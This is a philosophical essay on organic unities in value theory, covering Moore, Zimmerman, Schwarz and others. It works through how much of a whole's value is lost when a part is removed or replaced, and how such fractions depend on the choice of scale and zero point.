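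By "reasons", Dancy must mean reasons to care about something for its own sake. There is strong reason to protect a diabetic's supply of insulin, but nobody infers from this that insulin is good as an end. Moore can deny that there is any reason to care about a worthless part for its own sake, and say that we should protect it because the whole cannot exist without it.

Brown goes further and argues that the link between values and reasons counts against Dancy, since keeping the values of parts fixed is what preserves that link. One point in Brown's favour is that people choose between whole outcomes. If John could stop gloating while Mary's pain continued, the situation would improve from −30 to −20. The difference of 10 measures the strength of his reason to stop, and no separate fact about the value of his pleasure seems to be needed. Dancy could answer that the −10 he assigns to the pleasure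 explains where the difference comes from and is not an extra reason. Fletcher sets this part of Brown's case aside and replies only to the argument from simplicity.

### Zimmerman: being pleased is too incomplete to have value

Moore and Dancy both assume that John's being pleased has some value. Zimmerman rejects this assumption. He adopts an account on which a state consists of someone's having a certain property at a certain time. If John is pleased at Mary's pain, he is also simply pleased, and he is pleased in virtue of being pleased at her pain. Zimmerman treats the less specific state as part of the more specific one.

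Zimmerman then asks how we should feel about John's being pleased, considered apart from what pleases him. The pleasure could be innocent or malicious, and the description doesn't specify which, so he concludes that we should withhold any attitude towards it. He calls such a state *evaluatively inadequate*, meaning that it is not good, bad or neutral. A neutral state has a value of zero, but an inadequate one has no value at all, much as an unfinished sentence is neither true nor false. So nothing worth +5 is present when John gloats. The fuller state of being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, and no good part has to be defeated to reach that value.

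A natural objection is that pleasure does seem good when imagined on its own. Zimmerman replies that one is then imagining a different state, John's being *just* pleased, which is a pleasure that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate and neither deserved nor undeserved. That state may be good, but it is no part of John's pleasure in Mary's pain, because that pleasure is inappropriate. On this diagnosis, Moore's defenders have evaluated one state and counted its value toward that of another.

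The idea that a state can be too thin to evaluate also applies to cases without malice. Zimmerman considers a simple hedonist who calculates the value of a pleasure by multiplying its duration by its intensity, so that a pleasure with a duration of 10 and an intensity of 5 is worth 50. The bare fact that John is pleased includes neither number, so she cannot calculate a value and can say that it has no value as it stands. She does not need to know the pleasure's object, and will assign 50 whether John is pleased at Mary's pain or at a sunset. Someone who thinks that malice matters will need to know the object too.

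Adding up the values of these states can count the same value twice. Suppose that John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting down and smoking a cigar. This state includes his being pleased at her pain while sitting, and also his being pleased at her pain. If each of these is worth −10, the parts of the cigar-smoking state sum to −20, although sitting and smoking make nothing worse. Zimmerman avoids the double counting by adding only *basic* values. On his definition, a state has basic value if it has value and none of its parts does. John's being pleased at Mary's pain has basic value, but the states that add sitting or smoking do not, because they have that state as a part.

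Noah Lemos, a philosopher who defends Moore's principle, objects that it is surely better for John to be pleased than for Jane to be in pain, even if we know nothing more about either of them. This would be puzzling if neither state had value. Zimmerman replies that it is fitting to prefer John's being pleased for the sake of the fuller states that must lie behind the two descriptions, rather than for its own sake. This is a good answer for the simple hedonist, on whose behalf he gives it, because she thinks every fuller state of pleasure is good. Someone who thinks some pleasures are bad would have to base the preference on what the fuller states are likely to be.

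Zimmerman's account of basic value also faces a technical difficulty. In *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, Perrine argues that the account, as Zimmerman developed it in an earlier book, leads to a contradiction given one plausible assumption about value. Perrine thinks we should keep the assumption and replace the account, and offers an alternative meant to preserve its attractive features. So even if this definition fails, the idea that some states are too incomplete to have value may survive.

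Compassion is harder for Zimmerman to explain than malice. Suppose that Jane is pained by Mary's pain and that her compassion is good, which Zimmerman doubts but grants for the sake of argument. He once treated this case like John's, as a whole whose parts all lack value. He now considers that a mistake, because it seems right to regret Jane's pain while applauding her compassion. If her pain is worth −50 and her compassion is worth +10, the additive view requires another +60 from elsewhere in the whole. Zimmerman suggests that it might lie in a further part, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion. He admits that he has no argument for this, but says he knows of no good reason to reject it.

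W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who accepted organic unities, gives one reason to be suspicious. He held that when elements stand in a certain relation, their standing in it cannot fairly be counted as another element. Zimmerman answers that this is less obvious for states than for physical objects, because an instance of a relation might be part of a state. But a part called "appropriateness", whose value is always whatever the sum requires, would play exactly the same role as Moore's value as a whole, so adding it would save the additive view but change little else.

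Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues more generally that whether values add up matters only for certain ways of dividing things into parts, roughly those where both the parts and the wholes could exist independently. John cannot be pleased without being pleased in some more specific way, so his being pleased is not a part of this sort. Two separate pleasures would be parts of this sort. If Brown is right, Zimmerman could be correct that the values in John's case add up and still have shown little about how the values of complete states compare.

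### What a removal leaves

Take again the enjoyment of a real discovery, worth 100 when the discovery alone is worth 5 and the enjoyment alone 10. The accounts describe the loss of the discovery differently:

| Account | Before | After the discovery is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Enjoyment 10, discovery 5, combination 85 | The enjoyment is still worth 10, and the 85 has gone |
| Conditional value | Enjoyment 95, discovery 5 | The enjoyment has fallen from 95 to 10 |
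| Zimmerman | Enjoying a real discovery 100 | That state has gone, and enjoying an imaginary discovery is worth 10 |

On Moore's account, the parts that remain are exactly as good as before, but on the conditional account they can lose value too. The person who enjoyed the discovery may feel the same, but the enjoyment has lost most of its value. How much each part loses depends on how the 100 was divided among the parts, and a different division would give the same totals.

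The value of many parts can also depend on a single condition. Kant thought that happiness is good only when it belongs to someone with a good will. If so, a person who loses their good will may keep all their pleasures, but none of them will still be good. Moore could describe the same loss by saying that the good will formed a valuable combination with each pleasure, or with all of them together.

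On Zimmerman's account, no surviving part has a value that could stay the same or fall. "Someone is enjoying something" was true before and after, but on this way of applying the account it was always too incomplete to have value. Only the fuller state of enjoying a real discovery had value, and that state no longer exists. Another complete state has replaced it and has to be evaluated separately. Zimmerman draws the same distinction between being pleased and being just pleased. Enjoyment without a real discovery may be worth 10 even if the original state didn't contain enjoyment worth 10.

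The loss is 90 per cent on all three accounts, and it would be 95 per cent if the enjoyment disappeared instead. Either removal therefore destroys nearly all the value, even on Zimmerman's view, which is additive. The arithmetic that limits an additive whole to at most one such part applies only when the removed parts have values of their own and the whole contains nothing bad. When the parts have no value and the whole is the smallest state that has any, the sum has a single term, and removing any one of several parts can eliminate it.

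Whether they do depends on how much a state must include before it has value. Someone could accept Zimmerman's account and hold that the enjoyment is complete enough to have its own value whether or not the discovery is real, in which case losing the discovery would remove only the discovery's share of the value. The account is compatible with views on which every state has value, and with an extreme view on which only the entire actual world does, though Zimmerman suspects the truth is somewhere in between. On the extreme view, there are no separate values to add, and removing any one part of the world would leave a different world that might be worth almost as much or almost nothing.

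## When removing one part destroys most of the value

How much value is lost when a part is removed depends on how good the remainder is. Moore's way of dividing up the total value makes this loss easy to calculate. Using his account doesn't affect the result, since defenders of conditional value can reach the same totals.

Let v(i) be the value that part i has by itself, and let H(W) be the value of W as a whole, which arises only from the combination. For any number of parts, Moore's formula is then

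V(W) = Σ v(i) + H(W)

where Σ v(i) is the sum of the values of all the parts. The parts on the list must not overlap, or the sum will count some value twice. Now take away one part, k. What remains, W − k, is a smaller whole, which may have some value as a whole too:

V(W − k) = Σ v(i) for every part except k + H(W − k)

Subtracting the smaller whole's value from the original gives the loss:

loss from removing k = v(k) + H(W) − H(W − k)

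The loss is the part's own value plus any value of combination that disappears with it. In the example of the enjoyed discovery, the discovery is worth 5, the enjoyment 10 and their combination 85. Removing the discovery leaves the enjoyment with nothing to combine with, so H(W − k) is 0 and the loss is 5 + 85 − 0 = 90 out of 100.

Removing k destroys most of the value when V(W − k) is small compared with V(W). Unless good and bad cancel out, the other parts are then worth little by themselves and the smaller whole has little value as a whole. The missing part's own value doesn't affect the value of what remains. It could be zero, as Moore thinks it often is, or large.

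Many wholes do not meet these conditions. Moore says that when we love an admirable person, the person has great value of their own, unlike a painting. If the person is worth 60 and our affection brings the total to 100, the total is still 60 after the affection ends. A choir that loses one of its forty singers also keeps most of its value, because it keeps nearly all its harmony and H(W − k) is therefore close to H(W).

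### Moore's three parts

Moore gives his fullest example in *The Ideal*. He thinks the best kind of aesthetic appreciation includes an awareness of beautiful qualities (which he calls "cognition"), an emotion appropriate to them, and a true belief that the beautiful thing exists.

Moore argues that emotion is necessary to the value of appreciating beauty, because we do not give the highest praise to someone who sees a picture's beautiful qualities, and knows they are beautiful, but feels nothing. To show that cognition is equally necessary, he asks what the emotion proper to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be worth in a person who was conscious of no notes. He also imagines a listener who hears every note and has the right emotion, but notices none of the melodic or harmonic relations between the notes. This listener misses the beauty, because even the symphony's smallest beautiful elements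 depend on those relations.

Moore thinks that true belief has as little value by itself as the cognition or the emotion. Adding it to only one of them does not produce anything very good, but adding it to both together makes a great good much greater. The numbers below are invented to fit this ranking, with each part worth 1 by itself.

| What is present | Sum of the parts | Value as a whole | Total | Fraction lost |
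|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, emotion and true belief | 3 | 97 | 100 | – |
| Cognition and emotion | 2 | 58 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Cognition and true belief | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Emotion and true belief | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.97 |

Removing the emotion reduces the value by 1 + 97 − 1 = 97, and so does removing the cognition. Removing the belief reduces it by 1 + 97 − 58 = 40, which is a serious loss but leaves a great good behind. The three parts have equally little value by themselves, and nearly all the value of the whole comes from their combination. The size of the loss therefore depends on how good the remaining pair is. Cognition and emotion are very valuable together without the belief, but neither has much value with the belief alone. Cognition and emotion, unlike the belief, are *jointly necessary parts*, meaning that each must be present for the whole to have much value.

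Moore examines the value of true belief carefully, because we could easily prefer truth to illusion just because true beliefs are useful or because the thing believed in may itself be good. He therefore imagines someone who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, none of which is real. The illusion is perfect, so it never leads to disappointment. He judges a universe containing only this person to be much worse than one in which the scenery and the people exist.

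Part of that difference is the value of the people themselves. To show that there is more to it, Moore compares a person who believes in beautiful things that really exist with a person who merely imagines them. The things exist in both cases, yet he finds a great difference in value. He also considers a lover whose beloved does not exist, although someone exactly like the beloved does. He thinks this is less satisfactory than loving the person who exists, even though the world contains equally good people either way.

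According to Moore, appreciation based on a false belief is worse than appreciation of something purely imagined. We might score the first at 50 and the second at 60. He still counts the deluded person's state as a great good, because the person is aware of beautiful qualities and responds to them fittingly. Yudkowsky was harsher about a mind that only seems to have made discoveries and found love, and called its future dull. They disagree about how much value remains when the belief is false, and the principle of organic unities cannot settle that.

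Moore also thinks a true belief can compensate for deficiencies in other parts of the whole. Appreciating a real landscape of modest beauty may be as good as appreciating a far lovelier imaginary one, or better. So greater beauty could in principle make up for the loss of the true belief.

The two losses of 97 per cent depend on Moore's judgement that cognition and emotion are worth little apart. He supports this mainly by asking readers to imagine each without the other, and some will judge differently. Someone who thinks the feeling aroused by Beethoven's Fifth would be worth 60 in silence will say that losing the music destroys less than half the value.

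Pleasure may also be essential to a whole's value. Moore thinks that it adds much more to a good whole than it is worth by itself, and he suggests, without committing himself, that only wholes containing some pleasure have any great value. If so, losing the pleasure would be as disastrous as losing the emotion or the cognition.

### Replacing a part

A part can do more damage by giving way to something else than by disappearing. If the emotion appropriate to beauty has an ugly object instead, Moore says, the whole state of mind is often bad in a high degree. When m takes the place of k, the formula becomes

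loss from replacing k with m = v(k) − v(m) + H(W) − H(W with m in place of k)

If awareness of ugly qualities is worth 0, the emotion and the belief are still worth 1 each, and the new whole has a value as a whole of −42, the total is −40. The loss is 1 − 0 + 97 + 42 = 140, or 140 per cent of the original value, compared with 97 per cent when the awareness of beauty simply disappears.

In this example, removing the part leaves almost no value because the remaining parts are nearly worthless and do not combine into something bad. Replacing a part can bring the value well below zero. Moore thinks that a universe containing only minds absorbed in cruelty or lust would be far worse than no universe at all, even though those minds have the same emotion that the greatest goods require.

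Not every mistaken object has this effect. Moore distinguishes an error of judgement, in which someone credits a thing with beautiful qualities it lacks, from an error of taste, in which someone admires qualities that are really ugly. Suppose Anna loves Ben for a kindness he lacks, while Clara loves him for his actual cruelty. On Moore's view, Anna's state of mind may still be a great good, because the quality she admires is admirable. Clara's state of mind is bad even though she is right about Ben.

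Replacing the emotion can be just as harmful. Moore counts the hatred of good or beautiful things among the great evils, and he thinks a true belief makes this evil worse. A belief that adds 40 to the value of one person's admiration of a landscape might subtract 20 from the value of another person's contempt for it. For Moore, the belief by itself is worth 1 in both minds, so the change of sign comes entirely from H.

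Outside thought experiments, it is often hard to tell whether a part has been removed or replaced. A visitor who stops looking at a painting usually looks at something else, and whether much value is lost depends on what that is. Anyone who claims that a good is fragile should therefore say what, if anything, replaces the missing part.

### Organic wholes that are not fragile

None of these collapses follows from the principle of organic unities alone, though Moore sometimes writes as if one did. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* he says that if we take away a part, "what remains is not what was asserted to have intrinsic value". In *The Ideal* he calls it "utterly untrue" that a thing may keep its value while losing some of its qualities. But he adds that the changed thing may have as much value as the original, or more. Because the remainder is a different thing, we have to judge its value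 afresh.

Moore was arguing against idealist philosophers who pictured perfection as a purely spiritual existence but mostly agreed that appreciating art and nature is good. He replied that this appreciation includes an awareness of material qualities such as colours, so a world without any such qualities would lack many of the greatest goods we know, and perhaps all of them. He still could not rule out that such a world might be better than ours in some way nobody can imagine. Even in this case, then, we cannot tell how good the world would be without a part just from knowing that the part is essential to a particular good.

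The value of a whole can come entirely from the combination of its parts, even if losing any one part would destroy little of that value. Moore says that contemplating part of a beautiful object may have no value, though contemplating the whole will be worth less if it leaves that part out. It need not be worth much less. For example, seeing any single tile of a hundred-tile mosaic might be worth 0, seeing all of them 100, and seeing the mosaic with one tile missing 98. All the value comes from the combination, since the tiles' separate values add up to 0, but removing any one tile from the complete mosaic destroys only 2 per cent of it.

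H can also be negative, making the whole worth less than the sum of its parts. In *Is value additive?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that he likes riding his bike and listening to music, but not both at once, because he can't focus on either. If each activity is worth 10 and H is −15, doing both is worth 10 + 10 − 15 = 5. Giving up the music removes both its 10 and the −15, so the total rises by 5 to 10.

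*The Ideal* concludes from this possibility that the best whole may leave out some good things. Suppose that goods worth 10, 20 and 30 conflict, so that H is −25 and together they are worth only 35. If leaving out the good worth 10 removes the conflict, the other two are worth 50. In general, omitting a good part k is an improvement when H(W − k) exceeds H(W) by more than v(k). Moore adds that the best whole might contain none of the good things we know.

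Moore did not think that this entitled anyone to leave things out. We can compare only what we can imagine, so we have no right to assert that some unimaginable state is better than every state we know. He complained that philosophers describing heaven had usually omitted great goods without any visible gain. He put the burden of proof on them, since a whole containing two great goods is often clearly better than either good alone. This is a reason to expect some loss when a good thing disappears, but not a reason to expect a large one.

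A change can lower the value that comes from the combination while raising the total. Moore thinks compassion for real suffering is better, as a whole, than compassion for imagined suffering. But he also thinks real suffering is always bad enough to make the total negative. If compassion for a character in a tragedy is worth 20, real suffering is worth −50, and combining compassion with real suffering adds 10, the total is −20. Replacing the real suffering with a tragedy loses the extra 10 but raises the total by 40, to 20.

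### What addition cannot deliver

On the additive view, H is zero for every whole, including what remains after a part is removed, so removing k reduces the value by v(k). The fractions of the whole's value lost by removing each part separately therefore add up to 1, so if no part is bad, there can be at most one part whose removal destroys most of the value.

Two fatal losses are therefore evidence of an organic unity, at least when no part is bad and each part can disappear without taking another with it. When the whole has only two parts, a and b, the loss formula shows how much of the value must come from the combination:

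fraction lost with a + fraction lost with b = 1 + H(W) / V(W)

For the enjoyed discovery, the fractions lost are 0.95 and 0.90. Their sum, 1.85, exceeds 1 by 0.85, so the combination is worth 85 out of 100. If each of two losses would destroy at least 90 per cent of the value, then H, the value of the combination, must be at least 80 per cent of the total.

Losses just above half require a much smaller H. Losing either part destroys more than half the total value whenever H, the value added by combining the parts, is greater than the difference between their separate values. If the parts are worth 50 each and combining them adds 2, the total is 102, and losing either part destroys 52, or about 51 per cent. Such a good meets the definition of fragility, but almost half its value survives, unlike in the empty futures Yudkowsky describes.

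How much value is lost therefore depends on how much each part is worth alone. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) discusses theories on which what is good for a person is a combination, such as having knowledge and taking pleasure in it. Hurka calls a theory radical if it gives neither part any value alone, and moderate if it gives them some value alone and extra value together. On a radical theory, losing either part destroys all the value. But Hurka thinks that each part may have substantial value by itself, and that the value of the whole may be just the sum. If the knowledge is worth 60, the pleasure is worth 40 and their combination adds nothing, only losing the knowledge destroys more than half the value, and 40 per cent still remains.

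When removing any one of several parts would destroy most of a whole's value, the organic unity that explains this may be what remains rather than the original whole. For example, three panels of a painted altarpiece might be worth 10 each and 30 together. If one goes missing, the other two may look mutilated and be worth only 5 as a pair. H, the value of a whole minus the summed value of its parts, is 0 for the complete work and −15 for what remains, so the loss is 10 + 0 + 15 = 25, or 83 per cent. The loss is the same whichever panel is missing. By Moore's definition, each damaged altarpiece is an organic unity, although the complete one is not.

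### Bad parts, and parts that disappear together

The limit on addition fails if the whole has a bad part. A holiday with two delights worth 10 each and a headache worth −10 is worth 10 in total, and losing either delight leaves 0. The fractions of the total lost by removing each part still add up to 1, but they are now 1, 1 and −1, because removing the headache would double the total. If a holiday had five delights worth 10 each and something bad worth −40, losing any one delight would reduce its value to 0.

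This is a collapse in the balance of good over bad, and the remaining delights are as good as before. Removing the bad part first distinguishes it from Moore's case. Without the headache, the holiday is worth 20, and losing either delight destroys half of that. Moore's example of aesthetic appreciation contains nothing bad to remove, so losing either part still destroys most of the value. The distinction matters for claims about whole worlds, which contain a great deal that is bad. If a world is only slightly better than nothing, losing any one of its larger goods might eliminate its total value, even on the additive view.

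The limit also fails when removing one part also removes others. Imagine a world that contains friendship worth 60, other pleasures worth 30 and an unseen landscape worth 10. Consciousness may have no value of its own, but friendship and pleasure depend on it, so removing it would leave only the landscape and destroy 90 per cent of the value. Removing everyone but one contented person would end all friendship and destroy 60 per cent. These fractions add up to 1.5 because both include the lost friendship. Either removal would destroy most of the world's value, even though that value is a plain sum.

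Yudkowsky's universe of discoveries that nobody experiences is weaker evidence for holism than it first appears, because removing consciousness also removes every pleasure and every friendship. Someone who adds up such goods can agree that the result is worth almost nothing. She will have more trouble explaining a loss that destroys most of the value but leaves the goods on her list in place. Yudkowsky's endless replay looks like such a loss, since each repetition is as good as any moment a human has had.

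Moore's own example may also involve parts that can't be separated. If an emotion directed at an object is a single thing, as Hurka argued in *Moore in the Middle*, then nobody could remove the awareness of the symphony and keep the same emotion. Losing either the awareness or the emotion would still be disastrous, because it would destroy one valuable state of mind. We would not need to attribute the value to a combination of two nearly worthless parts.

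Schwarz offers defenders of the additive view a more general way to accept that losing any one of several parts can destroy most of the value. He argues that when values do not seem to add up, we have overlooked something we value. In Kant's case of happiness without a good will, he suggests that the missing value is people getting what they deserve. His test is to replace one component of a state with another. If the same replacement makes some states better and others worse, the list of components is incomplete.

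The emotion in Moore's example fails this test, because it improves an awareness of beauty and spoils an awareness of ugliness. By the same reasoning, one could count the fit between the emotion and its object as a component. The enjoyed discovery would then consist of a discovery worth 5, an enjoyment worth 10 and a fit between them worth 85. Its value would be the sum of these parts, but removing the discovery or the enjoyment would still destroy as much value as before, because the fit would disappear too.

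Ross would object that a relation between parts is not another part, and Zimmerman is unsure whether Ross is right, but the size of the loss is the same either way. Schwarz says that his additive hypothesis is compatible with any assignment of values to complete states, so it permits any number of fatal losses. Only people who add up the values of things that can exist without each other are limited to one fatal loss. They can accept that losing the enjoyment would be a catastrophe, or that losing the discovery would be, but not both.

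## What it means to lose most of the value

The claim that a missing part destroys 90 per cent of a state's value is stronger than the claim that the state was better with the part. Suppose we know only that enjoying a real discovery is better than having the same enjoyment without a discovery, which is better than having neither. All three scales below are consistent with that ranking.

| Scale | Discovery and enjoyment | Enjoyment alone | Neither | Fraction lost with the discovery |
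|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | 200 | 110 | 100 | 0.45 |

Scales A and B put the states in the same order, so we can't tell from the order alone whether the loss is 90 or 10 per cent. Abbas (2010) points out in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that any rescaling that keeps the order will do when we only want a ranking.

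Scale C adds 100 to every number on scale A. The gaps between the states stay the same size, but the loss is now 45 per cent, so the value no longer counts as fragile. The same thing happens with temperature scales. A fall from 20 to 10 degrees Celsius halves the number, but on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same fall is from about 293 to 283, or roughly 3 per cent.

Moving the zero also affects Moore's definition of an organic unity. On scale A, the discovery alone is worth 5 and the enjoyment alone 10, so the whole is worth 85 more than their sum. On scale C, the same parts are worth 105 and 110, and the whole is worth 15 less than their sum. The surplus has become a deficit, although no state has become better or worse relative to any other.

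Anyone who says that most of the value is gone must therefore say which state is worth nothing. If z is the number assigned to that state, then

fraction lost = (V(S) − V(S without p)) / (V(S) − z)

Adding 100 to every number, including z, no longer changes the result, and neither does changing the unit. The formula requires a zero state and some way of comparing the sizes of differences in value. To show that more than half the value is gone, we only need to know that the drop from the full state to the damaged one is larger than the remaining drop to the zero state.

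### Measuring value by adding

Length has a natural zero because we can add lengths by laying rods end to end. A rod is twice as long as another if it matches two copies of the other laid end to end. We choose only the unit, so length has a *ratio scale*, on which it makes sense to say that one thing has twice or a tenth as much as another. If goods combined like rods, we could say that a state was worth twenty copies of its damaged version, so the damage had destroyed 95 per cent of its value.

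Rods obey a condition called *monotonicity*: if one rod is longer than another, it stays longer when we add the same piece to both. For value, the condition is that

a is better than b if and only if a with c is better than b with c.

Organic unities seem to violate the condition that adding the same thing to two options doesn't change which is better. A pleasant meal may be slightly better than a discovery nobody enjoys. Suppose we add to both the enjoyment of making that discovery, which someone could also feel by mistake. The discovery and the enjoyment together are then much better than the meal and the enjoyment, because with the meal, the person is enjoying a discovery that nobody has made.

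A single reversal like this makes additive measurement impossible. Such a measurement assigns each thing a number f so that better things have higher numbers and the number for a combination is the sum of the numbers for its parts. The proof is short:

1. Since a is better than b, f(a) > f(b).
2. Since b with c is better than a with c, f(b with c) > f(a with c).
3. By addition, f(b) + f(c) > f(a) + f(c), so f(b) > f(a), which contradicts step 1.

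The violation need not involve an inspiring or delightful whole. The philosopher Sven Danielsson's version of Moore's punishment example does not assume that retribution is good. Suppose that Alf and Beth commit equally bad crimes. Beth's crime followed by Beth's punishment is less bad than Alf's crime followed by Beth's punishment, since it is worse to punish the innocent than the guilty. Adding the same punishment to two equally bad crimes therefore makes one combination worse than the other. Chisholm's comparison of two similar paintings with a painting and a piece of music has the same structure.

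We can also define an organic unity as a whole that is involved in a violation of monotonicity. This definition does not depend on where we put the zero, because monotonicity involves only judgements of better and worse. Moore's definition, by contrast, requires meaningful sums to compare the whole with.

### Why conditional value does not restore addition

Defenders of conditional value, who let a part's value vary with its setting, seem able to avoid the problem by requiring monotonicity to hold only within a single situation. In a world where Beth commits her crime and goes to prison for it, they can say that her crime is less bad than Alf's. The ranking of the crimes then matches the ranking of the wholes.

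This implies that sending Beth to prison makes what she did less bad, which seems wrong. It is more natural to say that the crimes remain equally bad and that her punishment is less bad in combination with her own crime than with Alf's. But then the crimes are equally bad while the wholes are not, which violates even the weaker condition.

The enjoyed discovery raises the same problem. Suppose the enjoyment is worth 95 with the discovery and 10 with the meal. The meal is still better than the discovery, yet the discovery with the enjoyment is better than the meal with the enjoyment. A defender of conditional value could preserve monotonicity only by crediting the extra 85 to the discovery instead, and it is hard to see any other reason for doing so.

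Worlds without any punishment are a further problem for the weaker condition. The two crimes are equally bad in those worlds, so the condition implies that punishing Beth for her own crime would be no better than punishing her for Alf's. But people who think it worse to punish the innocent think so whether or not anyone is actually punished.

A defender could reply that only things that exist in a situation have value in it. That would rule out many ordinary comparisons, such as that it is better for John to be happy at noon than unhappy at noon, because he cannot be both. We could not measure fragility either, since a state with a certain part and the same state without it never exist together. If the defender allows comparisons across situations, the earlier problems return.

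If she does not allow them, each situation will probably contain too few combinations for addition to mean anything. Suppose b with c is the only combination, and the ranking from best to worst is b with c, a, b, c. The numbers 7, 5, 4 and 3 fit this ranking and make the combination equal to the sum of its parts. But 20, 5, 4 and 3 also fit the ranking, and 20 is not the sum of 4 and 3. With rods, we can rule out such alternatives by laying many rods end to end in different ways.

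Defenders of conditional value therefore have little advantage over Moore in measuring value. The same difficulty also arises outside organic unities. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel asks what natural way of joining things could make sense of adding up different people's well-being. He considers joining stretches of a life, whole lives, or propositions about what is basically good, and finds that each proposal commits us to highly controversial claims about the good.

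### Comparing a state with a gamble

We can also measure value without joining anything. Abbas describes a method from decision theory that uses three outcomes, ranked from best to worst. One looks for the probability p at which getting the middle outcome for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. To measure fragility, let the best outcome be the full state, the middle one the damaged state and the worst one the zero state. If the full state has the value 1 and the zero state 0, then

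V(damaged state) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the fraction lost is 1 − p.

Suppose we could have either Yudkowsky's endless replay for certain or a gamble between a rich and varied future and an empty universe. If the two options are equally good when the rich future has a 5 per cent chance, the replay is worth 5 per cent of the rich future, so losing variety destroys 95 per cent of the value. Few people have firm views about such small probabilities, but a fair coin toss between the rich future and the empty one is enough to test whether the value is fragile. If the toss is better than the certain replay, losing variety destroys more than half the value.

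We need a different gamble if the damaged state is worse than nothing, as when admiration of something beautiful is replaced by admiration of something ugly. The zero state is then the middle outcome, so we compare it with a gamble between the full state and the damaged one. If the gamble is exactly as good as the zero state when the full state has a probability of 2/7, the damaged state is worth −40 on a scale where the full state is worth 100, because 2/7 × 100 + 5/7 × (−40) = 0.

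This method does not require the value of a whole to be a sum, so organic unities do not interfere with it. Abbas uses it to represent a decision maker's preferences, but it does not presuppose subjectivism, because a realist can consider which option is better instead of which one somebody prefers. *The Coherence of Good* (1991) argues that the relation of being better, like the preferences of a rational person, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. These are the conditions under which a ranking of gambles can be represented by average values.

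The method also assumes that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected amount of good. Broome (1992) calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* and argues that it can be justified by connecting how we evaluate risky prospects with other contexts in which we weigh goods. If the hypothesis is false, the method may give the wrong fraction. Suppose that the full state contains 100 units of good and the damaged state 25, but that it is right to be cautious and rank gambles by the average square root of the good they offer. The square roots are 10 and 5, so the damaged state is as good as a coin toss between the full state and nothing. The method then gives a loss of 50 per cent, although 75 per cent of the good has gone, so caution about risk makes the good look less fragile than it is.

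This example assumes that units of good exist independently of gambles. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark relied on a similar assumption in objecting to John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism, which identified people's well-being with numbers derived from gambles. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that words such as "well-being" probably did not refer to any one quantity before decision theory. Several quantities fitted the way people used these words, and Harsanyi was entitled to choose one.

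If "value" is similarly indeterminate, there may be no fact about whether a loss is 50 or 75 per cent until we choose a method. But if the damaged state is no better than the zero state, all the value is gone whichever method we choose, and a ranking is enough to establish this. So Yudkowsky's claim that the future would contain almost nothing of worth is easier to make sense of, in its most extreme form, than a claim that exactly two-thirds of the value would disappear.

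Another response is to compare differences in value directly, without using gambles. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* favours this approach for intrinsic value. It considers the decision-theoretic model plausible only for some kinds of extrinsic value, such as the value of things as means, and it rejects the model that measures value by combining things, as length is measured by joining rods. To compare differences directly, we would judge whether the drop in value from the rich future to the replay is larger than the drop from the replay to the empty universe. This requires no assumption about risk, but it offers no further test to anyone who finds the two drops hard to compare.

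### Choosing the zero

Neither gambles nor direct comparisons of differences determine which state has zero value. Greaves notes that multiplying all the numbers derived from gambles by a positive constant, or adding any constant to them, doesn't change how the gambles rank. Two people could therefore agree about every gamble and still disagree about whether a good is fragile, because they assign zero to different states.

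Suppose two people agree that the rich future is 40 units better than the replay, and that the replay is 60 units better than an empty universe. One of them gives the empty universe a value of zero, so she thinks the loss of variety destroys 40 per cent of the rich future's value. The other thinks a future has to be more than 50 units better than an empty universe to be good at all. For him, the rich future is worth 50 and the replay 10, so the loss is 80 per cent.

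Health economists have a practical version of this dispute. They measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by how good the person's health is. By convention, being dead scores 0 and full health 1, so any condition worse than death has a negative score. *Drop Dead* (2020) challenges the assumption that this zero is necessary and notes that economists have not agreed on how low the negative scores can go. If a treatment raises a patient's score from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years, the gain is 2 quality-adjusted life years, and adding the same amount to both scores would not change it. Moving the zero does change the fraction of value lost, so it matters for fragility.

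The most suitable zero point depends on what is at risk. For the whole future, an empty universe is a reasonable choice, since it contains nothing good or bad. For one person's appreciation of a painting, it makes more sense to keep the rest of the world and remove only the appreciation. If we used an empty universe here too, the value of everything else would make the loss of the appreciation look tiny.

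### Average, product and minimum

Even with a fixed scale, we need to know how the value of a whole depends on its parts when some are present only to a degree. Suppose a good has five parts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (as good as it can be). Three simple rules for combining the scores are averaging them, multiplying them and taking the lowest.

| Scores of the five parts | Average | Product | Minimum |
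|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| One at 0, four at 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Two at 0.5, three at 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Under the average rule, losing one part removes a fifth of the value, however good the others are. Unequal weights would let one part matter more, but at most one part could account for over half the total. Under the other two rules, losing any part removes all the value.

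The product and minimum rules differ when several parts are slightly deficient. If all five parts are at 0.8, the product rule gives a loss of about two-thirds, even though no part is missing. The minimum rule gives a loss of one-fifth, the same as if only one part were deficient. Under the minimum rule, improving a part that is not the worst also doesn't increase the value of the whole.

Lamar (2009), in *Min-Additive Utility Functions*, combines the minimum with an additive rule. If we give equal weight to the minimum and the average, a good with one of its five parts missing and the other four complete scores 0.4 out of 1. Losing any one part then destroys 60 per cent of the value, so a good can be fragile in every part even if no single loss destroys all of its value.

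The figure of 0.33 depends on what a score of 0.8 means. Squaring every score would preserve each part's best level, worst level and the order in between, but 0.8 would become 0.64, and the product of five such scores would be about 0.11. The zeros in the second row would not change. So anyone who claims that small deficiencies multiply into a large loss has to justify the scores as well as the rule. The claim that a missing part destroys all the value does not depend on the scores in between.

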